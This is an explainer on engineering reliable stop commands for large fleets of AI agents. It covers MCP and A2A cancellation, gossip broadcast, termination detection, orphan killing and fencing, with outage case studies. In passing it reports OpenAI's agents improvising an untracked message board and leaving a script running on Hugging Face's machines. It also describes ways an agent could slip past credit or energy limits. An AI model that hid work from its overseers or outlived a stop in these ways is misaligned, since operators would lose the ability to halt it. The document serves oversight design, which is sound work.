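Resending leaves old copies of commands in the network, so a delayed "resume" is more likely to arrive after a newer "stop" and restart the machine. Discarding duplicates does not prevent this if the machine has not already received a copy of that "resume".

The usual remedy is to number the commands. If "resume" is number 41 and "stop" is number 42, a recipient that has acted on 42 ignores 41 if 41 arrives late. If they arrive in order, it carries out both and ends up stopped. The recipient only has to store the highest number it has acted on, but it must store that number on disk.

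However, the numbers must never go backwards. If the controller crashes and staff restore it from yesterday's backup, it may number its next stop command 30. A recipient that has already reached 42 will ignore that command, even though it is genuine. Two responders working from separate consoles can cause the same problem.

When someone presses an emergency stop button on a factory machine, the button stays down. Releasing it does not start the machine; somebody has to press "start" separately. Software can imitate this latched stop without numbering the orders in sequence, by giving every stop order a unique identifier and requiring each restart order to include the identifier of the stop it cancels. The recipient keeps both kinds of order on disk and runs only if it has a matching restart for every stop it has received.

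Suppose two responders issue stops A and B. A restart for A leaves the machine halted because B is still in force. Once a restart for B also arrives, the machine runs, and late copies of either stop have no effect. If the restart for A arrives before stop A, the recipient correctly ignores the stop, because the controller has already withdrawn it. Whether the machine may run depends only on which commands have arrived, not on their sequence or the number of copies. Maintenance crews follow the same principle when each worker puts a personal padlock on a machine's power switch, so that the machine can't start until every worker has removed theirs.

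### Cancelling tool calls in MCP

Two open protocols carry many of the requests that AI agents make, and both have cancellation messages. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic announced in 2024, an AI application (the client) asks a program (the server) to run a tool, such as a database search. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), one agent hands a task to another. The cancellation messages cancel work that an agent has handed over, but do not stop the agent itself. Responders need both these messages and a way to stop the agent, because a halted agent may leave tool calls running elsewhere.

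In the version of MCP dated 28 July 2026, how a client cancels a request depends on how it connects to the server. If they communicate through standard input and output, the client sends a notification naming the request to cancel. If they use HTTP, the client closes the connection where it is waiting for the response. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) calls the notifications "fire and forget", meaning the sender expects no reply.

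The server "should" then stop work, free its resources and send no response. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement. The server may ignore the cancellation if it does not recognise the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it. The specification does not limit which requests a server may treat as impossible to cancel.

The client therefore receives none of the four kinds of acknowledgement. It gets no response if the server has stopped, and may get none for a long time if the server has ignored the cancellation. If the cancellation arrives after the work has finished, the response may already be on its way, and the client should ignore it, even though it would show that the cancellation came too late. The protocol requires both sides to handle this overlap gracefully, but does not require the server to undo anything.

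Over HTTP, a server must treat any disconnection by the client as a cancellation, so a network fault can cause a false stop. According to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026), the July version also removed the means of resuming a broken response, so the client has to send the request again under a new identifier. If the tool made a payment just before the connection broke, the repeated request looks new, and the tool may pay twice unless it has its own protection against duplicates. A partition can also cause the opposite error, because it may discard traffic without closing the connection, and a busy server may take minutes to notice that the client has gone.

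Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension that longer jobs can use. The server answers a tool call with a task identifier, and the client checks on the task later. To cancel the task, the client sends a request. The server must acknowledge it, but this confirms only that it received the request, and the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as working afterwards, and it may end as completed if it finishes before the cancellation takes effect.

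A client can keep checking the task's status to learn what happened, but the extension also allows it to delete its record of the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. A client that loses the identifier cannot recover it by listing the running tasks, because the extension has no request for that. The designers treat this as a privacy gain, since a badly restricted list could reveal other people's tasks. But if the connection breaks while the server is sending the identifier, the task can become impossible to cancel through the protocol. An error indicating that a task does not exist is weak evidence of what happened to it, since servers may delete the records of expired tasks.

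The extension also changes what happens when a connection is lost. An ordinary HTTP request ends when the client disconnects, but a task is meant to survive a client's crash. If a client supports tasks, the server alone decides whether to create one for each call. The same tool call may therefore stop when the network fails or continue unsupervised.

This matters more as tasks spread. ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」* reports that on 24 November 2026 Anthropic announced the general release of Tasks in its Claude applications. A server can now run an entire agent in the background while Claude does something else. The rules may still change, since *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced a plan for two releases a year.

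### Cancelling another agent's task in A2A

Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists 1.0.0 as the latest release. An agent that receives a cancellation request attempts to cancel the task and returns the task's updated state, though "success is not guaranteed". This reply is more informative than MCP's empty acknowledgement because it can report that the task is cancelled. The client has to trust that report, since A2A is designed to let agents work together without revealing their internal state.

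If the request arrives after the task has finished, the agent returns an error indicating that it cannot cancel the task. The specification gives finished tasks only as an example of when this error applies, and elsewhere allows for tasks that an agent cannot cancel at their current stage. A client that receives the error should therefore check the task's state before assuming the work is over. Implementations also vary. The command described in Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* returns a finished task's state unchanged, and Agno's *Cancel Agent Task* excludes agents of the type RemoteAgent from cancellation.

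A controller can safely resend an A2A cancellation request, because repeated cancellations have the same effect as one. However, it cannot tell from a "task not found" error whether the task has stopped. If the first request succeeds but the network loses the reply and the agent deletes its record of the task, the second request may produce this error. The A2A Protocol specification also advises agents to give the same answer for tasks that do not exist and tasks that the client has no right to see, so a controller using the wrong credentials could get the same error while the task is still running.

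The client also needs the task's identifier, which the receiving agent creates. By default, a request to start a task returns only when the task ends or needs input, so the client may not have the identifier while the task is running. The client can get it sooner by asking for an immediate reply or streaming updates. Unlike MCP's extension, A2A lets a client list the tasks it is allowed to see and filter them by state, which helps a responder who has lost track of what is running.

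Closing a connection does not cancel an A2A task. If a partition cuts off the client, the protocol leaves the task running, and the client must reconnect to cancel it.

A cancelled task accepts no further messages, so an old "continue" cannot revive it. This is a latched stop, but it covers only that task. A client can start a new task in the same conversation, and the new task can inherit the cancelled one's context. Another agent that is still handing out work can restart the same job a second later under a new identifier.

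## Getting a stop command to thousands of machines

To halt a whole fleet, the controller has to send the same command to every machine, which is called a broadcast. The obvious method, best-effort broadcast, is to go down a list and resend the command to each machine until it replies. If the controller keeps working, every working machine eventually delivers the command, meaning its network software hands it to the supervising program. If the controller crashes partway through, this method doesn't guarantee that any machine will deliver the command.

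Suppose a controller manages five machines, A to E. It sends "stop" to A and B and then crashes. A and B halt, while C, D and E keep running. Nothing will resend the command, because only the controller had a record of which machines still needed it.

Forwarding fixes this. The first time a machine receives "stop", it sends the command to all the others, and it ignores later copies. A now passes the command to C, D and E, and they halt too. If A crashes after reaching only C, then B or C will forward it to D and E. This is called reliable broadcast. If one correct machine, meaning one that does not crash, delivers the command, all correct machines eventually do. The guarantee assumes that faulty machines stop sending messages rather than send false ones, and that messages between working machines eventually get through. A machine cut off by a partition therefore has to wait until the network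 recovers.

Reliable broadcast still allows a machine to deliver a command and then crash without any other machine receiving it. Suppose the controller reaches only A before crashing. A halts, reports this to the operators' console and crashes before forwarding the command. B, C, D and E never receive it, but an operator who sees A's report may assume that the stop is spreading. Uniform reliable broadcast prevents this by guaranteeing that if any machine delivers the command, even one that then crashes, all correct machines eventually deliver it.

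To achieve that, A must wait to deliver the command until it knows that three of the five machines, including itself, hold a copy. As long as no more than two machines crash, at least one of those three survives to forward it. But A's agent keeps running during the wait. For runaway agents, A should halt its agent and report "halted" to the console immediately, then report "the order will reach everyone" once three machines have the command.

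In all these schemes, the supervisor has to keep running after it halts its agent. If the command shuts down the whole machine, the machine can't forward anything afterwards.

### Gossip

Forwarding a stop command to everyone creates little traffic for five machines, which send 20 messages between them, but a lot for a large fleet. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that around 30,000 AI agents were working at any given time on its most-used internal platform. If each agent had its own supervisor and every supervisor forwarded a stop command to all the others, they would send about 900 million messages. At 200 bytes each, that is 180 gigabytes of traffic for one command.

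Gossip needs far fewer. In every round, each machine that has the command sends a copy to another machine chosen at random. The system doesn't track which machines already have it. Demers and colleagues studied the method in 1987 as a way to keep copies of a database up to date. *Simple and Optimal Randomized Fault-Tolerant Rumor Spreading* (2012) credits them with the first analysis of rumour spreading as a communication protocol.

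At first, almost every message reaches a machine that has not heard the command, so the number of informed machines roughly doubles each round. With *n* machines, this phase takes about log₂ *n* rounds. Near the end, about *n* informed machines are each picking a recipient at random, and most of their messages go to machines that already have the command. The chance that all of them miss a given uninformed machine is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, or about 37%. The number of uninformed machines therefore shrinks by a factor of *e* (about 2.72) each round, and reaching the rest takes about ln *n* rounds. *Strong Robustness of Randomized Rumor Spreading Protocols* (2010) explains that Frieze and Grimmett proved in 1985 that the total is close to log₂ *n* + ln *n*.

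For 30,000 agents, this comes to 14.9 + 10.3, or about 25 rounds. The table shows average progress starting from one informed machine, at 0.2 seconds per round.

| Round | Time | Machines with the command | Machines without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 seconds | about 1,000 | about 29,000 |
| 15 | 3 seconds | about 17,300 | about 12,700 |
| 20 | 4 seconds | about 29,800 | about 200 |
| 25 | 5 seconds | nearly all | about 1 |

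An operator who wants to be fairly sure of reaching every machine should allow more than 25 rounds. Five extra rounds lower the chance that any machine still hasn't received the command to about 1%. Doubling the size of the fleet adds only 1.7 rounds.

By round 25 the machines have sent about 300,000 messages, or ten each. They would keep sending indefinitely, because in the basic protocol no machine can detect when every machine has received the command. One remedy is to put the round number in the message and have every machine stop sending after round 30.

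A fixed schedule is faster when nothing breaks. If each machine has a list of whom to tell and when, so that no message is wasted, the command reaches all 30,000 in 15 rounds. But such schedules suffer "greatly from failures", according to *Asymptotically Optimal Randomized Rumor Spreading* (2010). The first machine the controller tells is responsible for passing the command to half the fleet, and if it crashes before doing so, about 15,000 agents keep running.

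The controller could also send all 30,000 copies itself. They total 6 megabytes, which a one-gigabit link carries in about a twentieth of a second, so gossip isn't needed for speed at this size. Using both methods is still sensible, because gossip can finish delivering the command when the controller can't. In the earlier example of a controller that crashed after reaching 4,000 of 10,000 machines, gossip would leave about one machine without the command after ten more rounds, or two seconds.

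### Gossip when messages get lost

*Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited (Long Version)* (2023) analyses the case where each message gets through only with probability *p*. The number of informed machines then grows by a factor of 1 + *p* per round instead of doubling, and the number of uninformed ones shrinks by a factor of *e*ᵖ. Reaching all *n* machines takes about log₁₊ₚ *n* + (ln *n*)/*p* rounds.

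With 10% of messages lost, *p* is 0.9, and 30,000 agents need 16.1 + 11.5 rounds, or about 27.5. The loss adds about half a second. With half of all messages lost, the command takes 46 rounds, or about nine seconds. Elsässer and Sauerwald had earlier proved that losses multiply the time by at most 6/*p* in a network of any shape. That looser limit allows an almost sevenfold increase at 10% loss. The exact analysis predicts a much smaller delay where every machine can reach every other.

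In another method, called pull, each machine contacts another at random every round to check for stop commands, instead of waiting to receive them. Pull is better at reaching stragglers. Near the end, almost any machine that a straggler contacts will have the command, so the straggler misses it only if the exchange fails. With 10% loss, the number of stragglers falls tenfold each round, compared with about 2.5-fold when machines only send, and the whole process takes about 21 rounds. However, machines have to keep checking even when there is nothing to stop.

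These figures assume that message losses are independent, which is not true during an outage, and that any machine can contact any other. The second assumption can be relaxed considerably. According to *Robustness of Randomized Rumour Spreading* (2019), sending to random neighbours stays about as fast after most connections are lost, provided the rest are spread fairly evenly.

Real fleets are often unevenly connected. Suppose 30,000 machines are split equally between two data centres, and only one gateway in each can contact the other site. If a gateway picks one of its 15,000 contacts at random each round, it will take 15,000 rounds on average to pick the other gateway, or 50 minutes at 0.2 seconds per round. Engineers can avoid this delay by making each gateway forward stop commands to the other site first.

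A controller can sometimes stop agents without contacting them. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that every action by the agents on Anthropic's platform passes through an online monitor before it takes effect. If such a monitor could refuse everything, telling it to do so would block new actions, although programs the agents had already started might keep running. Anthropic's figures are for individual actions the monitor blocked, about one in 47,000, not for a fleet-wide halt.

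### Why a restart needs more agreement than a stop

With gossip, commands arrive at different machines in different orders. This causes little trouble for a latched stop, but it does for a restart. The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") explains the difference. A program is monotone if new information never forces it to withdraw a conclusion.

Hellerstein and Alvaro's *Keeping CALM* (2019) contrasts the CALM theorem with negative results such as the two generals problem. According to the theorem, the programs that can give consistent results without coordination, meaning without machines waiting to hear from one another before they act, are exactly the monotone ones. Li and Lee (2025) prove the theorem in *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency*, using a simple model that treats coordination separately from computation.

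A single copy of any stop order establishes that somebody has ordered a stop, and no later message can make that false. Machines that have received different stop orders can therefore each halt correctly without checking with anyone.

An agent may run only if no stop is outstanding. Suppose Ana in London issues stop A and later withdraws it, but Ben in Tokyo issues stop B a second before her withdrawal. If a machine receives Ana's withdrawal before stop B, its agent resumes paying invoices. The agent halts again when stop B arrives, but those payments have already gone out.

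To avoid this, Ana's console has to query every other console that can issue stops for any outstanding stop, and wait for all the replies. If Ben's console is unreachable, the agents stay halted. A bad network can therefore delay a restart for hours without delaying a stop, which is preferable if the agents are dangerous. Ben can still issue a new stop just after his console replies. That stop would halt the agents again when it arrived, but Ana would not have overridden an existing order.

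*Complete CALM* (2026) points out that earlier versions of the theorem prove only that a non-monotone program needs coordination somewhere, without showing where to put it. For restarts, the consoles are a good place to coordinate, since a handful of them can agree on a restart before anyone sends 30,000 messages.

The theorem also shows a problem with selective stops. An order to halt every agent except those on an exemption list is not monotone if the list arrives separately and can grow. A machine may halt its agent and receive the agent's exemption a second later, but if it waits for the full list, the agent keeps running. The sender can solve this by including the complete list in the order.

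Researchers have proved the theorem for asynchronous networks, but *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) shows that half of it fails when machines broadcast in synchronised rounds. Some non-monotone programs then need no further coordination. For example, suppose every stop issued before noon must arrive within 0.2 seconds. As long as that limit holds, a machine that has received none by 0.2 seconds after noon can restart without checking with anyone, because none was issued.

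### Three withdrawals in practice

Nobody appears to have published measurements of a stop command sent to tens of thousands of AI agents. The nearest evidence comes from companies that had to quickly switch off or withdraw something across a very large network.

Google Cloud rents out computing, and its Service Control program checks each request from customers' software. On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control, along with a "red button" to turn it off. Google released the code region by region, but nothing during the release triggered the faulty part. On 12 June, an automated update put a policy with blank fields into Service Control's database, which copied the policy around the world within seconds. Service Control then crashed in every region.

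According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers found the cause within 10 minutes of the start. The red button, a switch Google had built two weeks earlier, was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes, and the rollout finished within 40. Full delivery took about half an hour from diagnosis, split evenly between preparing the switch and distributing it. The report does not explain why preparing an existing switch took 15 minutes.

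The outage continued after Google delivered the switch. In its large us-central1 region, the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded a database by all accessing it at once, so engineers had to slow the restarts. Google (2025) reports that the whole incident lasted three hours. The status page for customers was also down, and Google posted its first notice about an hour late.

On 5 December 2025, a kill switch caused an outage at Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up traffic for other companies' websites. Staff were protecting customers against a newly disclosed security flaw and wanted to turn off an internal testing tool that got in the way. To do this, they used the kill switch, which disables individual traffic rules. Cloudflare (2025) reports that staff followed the standard procedure and had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule that runs another set of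 rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but crashed when it tried to read the results the rule would have produced. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

In one Cloudflare outage, the command went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They sent the reversal at 09:11, and it reached the whole network by 09:12. Delivery took about two of the 25 minutes, and staff spent most of the rest working out what to do and getting access to their tools. Cloudflare admits in *Code Orange* (2025) that its own security systems kept staff from tools they needed during this outage and a longer one in November.

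CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released an update that crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company withdrew the update at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Machines that came online after that were unaffected. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) puts the number of affected machines at 8.5 million. A crashed machine could not receive a correction, and restarting it did not remove the update, which was a file on disk. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of the company's Windows installations were back online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July.

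| Case | Fault spread in | Correction ready after | Correction spread in | Recovery took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Seconds | About 25 minutes | About 15 minutes | About 3 hours in the slowest region |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | About 1 minute | 24 minutes | About 1 minute | 25 minutes |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Not published | 78 minutes | Could not reach crashed machines | More than a week |

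None of these companies was trying to stop a program that resisted, so an emergency with runaway agents could well go worse. The CrowdStrike case matters most for the design of a stop command. If a stop also disables the software that listens for a restart, someone will have to repair every machine that receives a false stop, which could be 30,000 machines. This is another reason to halt the agent and leave its supervisor running.

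### Instant delivery or a staged rollout

After their outages, all three companies decided to send changes out more slowly. CrowdStrike planned to start with a small group of machines and widen it gradually, and Google promised to distribute data in steps, with time to detect problems. Cloudflare had the most speed to give up, because its configuration system reaches 90% of its servers within seconds. *Code Orange* calls this speed a feature but concludes that it is "rarely necessary". Cloudflare (2026) reports that by May 2026, most of its internal configuration changes went out in stages and were automatically reversed if something broke. The new system can handle control flags like the one behind the December outage.

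The change also carried risks. Cloudflare (2026) traces an outage on 20 February 2026 to a faulty automated task that its engineers wrote as part of the same safety programme.

A stop command is one of the rare cases that need speed. Suppose an operator halts 1% of 30,000 agents, waits ten minutes, extends the halt to 10%, waits ten more and then halts the rest. The operator can catch a mistaken order after halting 300 agents instead of all of them, but if the agents are attacking somebody, 27,000 of them get an extra 20 minutes. Cloudflare mostly worries about mistaken orders because its customers lose money whenever traffic stops, but delay was the bigger danger for OpenAI in July 2026.

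Engineers can resolve part of the conflict by releasing each new version of the supervisor software in stages over several days, while still having it obey a stop command immediately. But staged releases are not enough. Google released its code region by region and Cloudflare's bug had been in place for years, yet both faults stayed hidden until a particular kind of instruction arrived everywhere at the same time. Engineers also need to test the stop itself. A controller could halt a random 1% of agents every week, covering every type of agent and every form of the command, and then check that the agents stopped and the supervisors kept running.

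It makes more sense to be cautious with restarts, which have to wait for agreement among the consoles anyway. Google's experience in us-central1 shows the risk of restarting everything at once. An operator can restart 300 agents, watch them for ten minutes and then continue. If each supervisor also waits a random time before restarting its agent, the agents won't all connect to the same database at once.

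The companies' other main remedy, trying to keep a service running when a configuration or check fails, is harder to apply to stop commands. When Cloudflare's servers receive a configuration they can't read, they now keep using the last good one where possible. If there isn't one, they either let traffic through or block it, depending on which does less harm. Google likewise decided that Service Control should let requests through when one of its checks fails. This makes sense for a web service because the outage is usually the greater harm, but a supervisor built on the same principle would leave its agent running when it received a garbled stop order.

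## Confirming that all the work has ended

If machines can hand each other tasks, an operator who has sent a stop command to a whole fleet can't confirm that the work is over by asking every machine whether it is idle. Suppose machines A and B process invoices. At 12:00:00, B sends A a task, which sits in a queue. At 12:00:01, A has nothing to do and reports that it is idle. B finishes its own work and reports idle at 12:00:02. The controller now has an idle report from every machine, and each report was true when it was sent, but at 12:00:03 the task arrives and A goes back to work.

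Bosilca, Bouteiller and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Credit Distribution Algorithms for Distributed Termination Detection*, count a job as terminated only when every process has finished and no message is in transit. Idle reports don't show whether a message is in transit, so processes A and B can both tell the controller they are idle while a task from B is still on its way to A. Asking again may not help, because A can finish that task, send another to B and be idle again by the time the controller asks.

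A latched stop, which makes a machine refuse any task until somebody restarts it, avoids the problem on the machines it covers. Once A has halted, a late task from B has no effect, so one report from each machine is enough. The problem remains for work that the stop allows to finish, such as a payment already under way, and for tasks that agents have passed to machines outside the controller's list.

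Counting messages is better than asking machines whether they are idle, but a single count can mislead. Suppose A reports that it has sent and received no tasks. A delayed task from B then reaches A, which sends two tasks back. B completes both, sends A one more and goes idle. B now reports two tasks sent and two received, so the totals match while a task is still on its way to A. The "four-counter" method that Bosilca and colleagues describe collects the totals twice and accepts the result only if all four numbers are equal. The second round includes the two tasks A sent, so the total sent rises from two to four and the controller has to try again.

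### A tree of replies

Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) showed how to detect the end of a job without polling the machines. Every task must eventually get exactly one reply. A machine can reply to most tasks at any time, but under a rule they describe as "very first in, very last out", it holds back its reply to the task that woke it until it has finished its work, replied to every other task it received, and received a reply to every task it sent.

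In the invoice example, the controller starts the job by giving A and B one task each and waits for two replies. B sends A the task that gets delayed. A finishes its original task and replies to the controller. B finishes too, but holds back its reply because it is still waiting for one from A. When the delayed task arrives, A becomes active again, does the work and replies to B. B then replies to the controller, which now has both replies and can declare the job over.

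The controller never declares the work finished too early. Every working machine is holding back a reply to the machine that woke it, which is holding back its own reply, and so on up to the controller. This chain can't form a circle, because a machine that has just woken up has no tasks outstanding with other machines. A task in transit also prevents the declaration, because its sender is still waiting for a reply.

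The controller also always learns that the work has ended. Once the work is over, a machine can be stuck owing at most one reply, and only if another machine owes it at least one, so no machine owes more replies than it is owed. Every missing reply is owed by one machine to another, so the two totals are equal, and each machine must owe exactly as many replies as it is owed. The controller owes none, so no machine owes it any.

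This method requires one reply per task. It handles any pattern of delegation, including loops, regardless of network delay or message order. But it is only guaranteed to work if the network eventually delivers every task and reply and no machine crashes.

### Adding up the credit

In a tree of replies, a parent has to keep running until all its children have answered. *Global Quiescence Detection Based on Credit Distribution and Recovery* (Mattern, 1989) removed that requirement, as did Huang's independent work. The controller starts with a total credit of 1 and hands it out with the work. A machine that delegates a task sends part of its credit along and keeps the rest. When the machine becomes idle, it returns its remaining credit to the controller. The work has ended when the controller has the full credit of 1 back.

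For example, a parent might delegate to two children, X and Y, and give away half of its credit each time.

| Event | Controller | Parent | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller starts the parent | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| Parent delegates to X | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| Parent delegates to Y | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Parent finishes | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| X finishes | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Y finishes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

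Now suppose the network loses the parent's message to Y. Y never starts, and its quarter of the credit is lost. The parent and X return their shares, so the controller's total reaches 3/4 and stays there forever, even though all the work is over. The same happens if Y does its task but the network loses the message returning its credit. The controller can't take 3/4 as proof that the work has ended, because the total would be the same if Y were still working. A lost message can therefore prevent the controller from confirming that the work has ended, but can't make it confirm this too early. In the terms used earlier, the algorithm keeps its safety property but loses liveness.

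Lost messages can be resent, but the controller then has to recognise duplicates. Suppose X returns its half, the acknowledgement gets lost, and X sends the half again. If the controller counts both copies, it reaches 1 while the parent and Y are still working. The tree of replies has the same weakness, because a reply counted twice can hide one that is still missing.

Rounding can also make the controller conclude that all the work has ended when it hasn't. If the parent hands out 54 tasks and halves its credit each time, it keeps 1/2⁵⁴. When all 54 tasks have finished, the controller should have 1 − 1/2⁵⁴, but adding the shares in the order they were handed out, in standard double-precision arithmetic, rounds the total to exactly 1, even though the parent could still be working. Mattern suggested using only powers of 1/2 and sending the exponent, a whole number, instead of the fraction.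 The controller still has to add the shares exactly.

Bosilca and colleagues use whole-number credits instead. A machine that runs out borrows more from the controller, which adds the loan to the total it expects back. The machine may not delegate any work until the loan arrives. This rule could help stop agents, since a controller that refused all loans after a stop would gradually prevent the remaining machines from spreading their work. The method also needs few control messages. For a single job that hops at random around 100 machines and takes about 1,000 hops, their formulas give at most about 200 messages, compared with around 100,000 for the four-counter method. They assume that the machines and the network are reliable, and leave the handling of lost messages to the underlying networking software.

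### Crashes and untracked work

When a machine crashes, the credit it holds is lost. Freiling, Majuntke and Mittal, in *On Detecting Termination in the Crash-Recovery Model*, proved that the controller cannot safely stop waiting for that credit if crashed machines may restart. Suppose one machine is working, all the others are idle, and the working one crashes and never restarts. The work has ended, so a correct algorithm must eventually announce it, say at 3 p.m. In another run, everything is the same until 3 p.m., but the machine restarts at 3:05 and resumes its work. The algorithm has the same information at 3 p.m. in both runs, so it makes the same announcement in the second run, where the work has not ended.

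Freiling and colleagues show that an algorithm can limit itself to a finite number of false announcements that all work has ended, each of which it later withdraws. This requires that no machine crashes and restarts forever, and that the controller's list of suspected crashes eventually becomes correct. They recommend the algorithm for jobs where a false announcement only causes delay. An operator about to tell a regulator that every agent has stopped needs a stronger guarantee.

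Their proof depends on the machine resuming work when it restarts. If every machine restarts in a halted state and checks for stop orders first, a crash ends the work on that machine. The controller still has to establish that the machine crashed and is not just cut off from the network.

For AI agents, a bigger weakness is that an all-clear covers only the tasks that the algorithm tracks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents improvised a message board. A request posted there would have carried no credit, so an agent could have returned its own share, read the board and started working again while the controller's total was 1. Whoever builds such a system has to attach the credit in software that the agents can't bypass.

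Other companies' machines would have to take part too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) argues that controls move out of an organisation's reach as its agents start dealing with agents run by others. A company can make its own machines return credit, but it can only ask a supplier to do so.

Testing the result directly therefore makes sense. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer reach its systems. It recommends running the drill on agents working as a team, because testing them one at a time would miss work that they hand to each other.

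### Orphans

*Remote Procedure Call* (Nelson, 1981) uses the word "orphans" for computations that sometimes continue after the program that requested them has stopped. In a remote procedure call, a program runs a procedure on another machine as if it were local, and that procedure may call a third machine. If the second machine crashes, the third keeps working on a result that nobody will collect. The script that OpenAI's agents left running on Hugging Face's machines could have become an orphan as soon as the agent that installed it stopped.

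Nelson's main remedy is extermination. Each machine keeps a list on disk of the machines it has called. When it recovers from a crash, it sends each of them a command to kill the work it had requested, and they pass the command on to any machines they had called. This adds almost no overhead in normal operation, but if a machine on the list is down or cut off, the recovering machine can't finish until it can reach that machine.

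Nelson proposed expiration for that case. Every call carries a time limit, any further calls made on its behalf inherit that limit, and each machine kills calls that have passed it. This works during a partition because no machine has to send a message. A machine waiting for its orphans to die must allow two intervals plus the largest difference between clocks. It allows one interval because a call may have only just begun, and another because machines check for expired calls only once per interval. With five-minute intervals and clocks that agree to within a second, the wait is ten minutes and one second. Machines would kill useful work if the limits were short, so Nelson suggested setting long ones and relying on them only when extermination fails.

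If the clocks can't be trusted, a machine can declare a new epoch, a number that every message then carries. Any machine that receives a message from a later epoch aborts all its work for other machines and ignores calls from earlier epochs. Nelson compared this to a master reset of the whole system. In a gentler version, each machine first checks whether its callers are still running and aborts only the orphans, meaning work whose callers are gone, but every machine in the network still ends up checking. Nelson had not implemented any of these algorithms.

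In the 1990s, researchers took up the problem again for mobile agents, programs that moved from computer to computer on a user's behalf, for example to find a cheap flight. Baumann (1997), in *A Protocol for Orphan Detection and Termination in Mobile Agent Systems*, pointed out that such agents may have no natural parent. One agent can create another, set it to report to a third that does not exist yet, and then end. The second agent is still useful, but a computer could not determine that by inspecting it.

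Baumann gave each agent an allowance he called energy. The computer hosting the agent deducts some for each service the agent uses and a little for the passage of time. An agent that is running low can send its owner a request for more and go to sleep, which uses energy more slowly. When the energy reaches zero, the host removes the agent. An owner can therefore stop an agent by refusing its next request.

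An agent could evade the limit by creating a child with a full allowance just before its own ran out, so a child's energy has to come out of its parent's. The system also has to cap how much energy an agent can hold. Baumann acknowledged several drawbacks. An owner who runs the main program only every other week would have to start it more often just to hand out energy, or give the agents so much that the limit meant little. The owner also can't stop an agent early, and how long it takes to end depends on how busy it is. If an agent has 600 units left and uses ten a second when working and one when asleep, it could last anywhere from one minute to ten.

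*The Shadow Approach* (Baumann and Rothermel, 1998) uses time instead of energy. The owner's program places a record called a shadow on a computer that is always online, so the program can disconnect. At regular intervals, each agent's host checks that the shadow still exists. If the shadow is gone, or if the host can't reach it before a timeout, the host kills the agent. Deleting the shadow therefore stops every agent that depends on it within one interval plus the timeout, which is ten and a half minutes for a ten-minute interval and a 30-second timeout. A child agent gets only the time its parent had left until the next check, which closes the same loophole as before. Agents also leave a trail of forwarding addresses, so an owner can try to find one and kill it sooner. But if the computer holding the shadow is unreachable for too long, all the agents that depend on the shadow die, which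 is a false stop if nobody wanted to stop them.

The methods make quite different assumptions, and those that can finish without hearing from the missing machine all rely on a time limit there.

| Method | What it assumes | What happens if a machine stays cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of replies | Every message eventually arrives and no machine crashes | The controller may wait for ever |
| Credit recovery | The same | The controller may wait for ever |
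| Extermination | Every machine eventually comes back within reach | Recovery never finishes |
| Expiration | Clocks agree to within a known limit | Orphans there die at their time limit |
| Epochs | Word of the new epoch eventually reaches every machine | Orphans there may carry on |
| Energy | Owners can be reached in time to refill their agents | Agents there die when their energy runs out |
| Shadow | Hosts can reach the shadow at each check | Agents there die within one interval plus the timeout |

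All of these methods also work only if the host machine follows the rules. A host that ignores the time limit can keep an agent running indefinitely.

### Starting a replacement

Confirmation matters most when somebody wants to start a replacement. Suppose an agent that pays invoices stops responding. If the controller starts a second copy while the first is still working behind a network partition, some suppliers will get paid twice. But if the controller waits for confirmation and the first machine never comes back, the remaining invoices will go unpaid.

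Nelson distinguished a strong guarantee from a weak one. Under the strong guarantee, every orphan is dead before its parent's work restarts on any machine. Under the weak one, a machine only has to kill its own orphans before it accepts new work from the same parent. Epochs provide only the weak guarantee. The old copy could still be paying invoices on machine C while the new one starts on machine D, because nothing from the new epoch has reached C. That would be harmless if the two copies shared no resources, but both spend from the same bank account.

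If the old copy's permission to run has a time limit, the controller can wait for the limit to expire. Otherwise it has to force the copy to stop, which engineers call fencing. The bluntest method is to cut the power. The controller sends the order to the switch that supplies power to the silent machine, and the switch acknowledges it, so this works even if the machine's software has crashed or been tampered with.

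The switch needs its own power supply and network connection. Many servers contain a small management computer that can turn off the rest of the machine, but if they share a power supply and it fails, the management computer stops responding too. The controller then can't tell whether the server is dead or only unreachable. Somebody also has to make sure that the machine doesn't resume the job when the power returns. Cutting the power doesn't stop work that has already left the machine. A payment order may still be crossing the network, and any tasks the agent had delegated become orphans.

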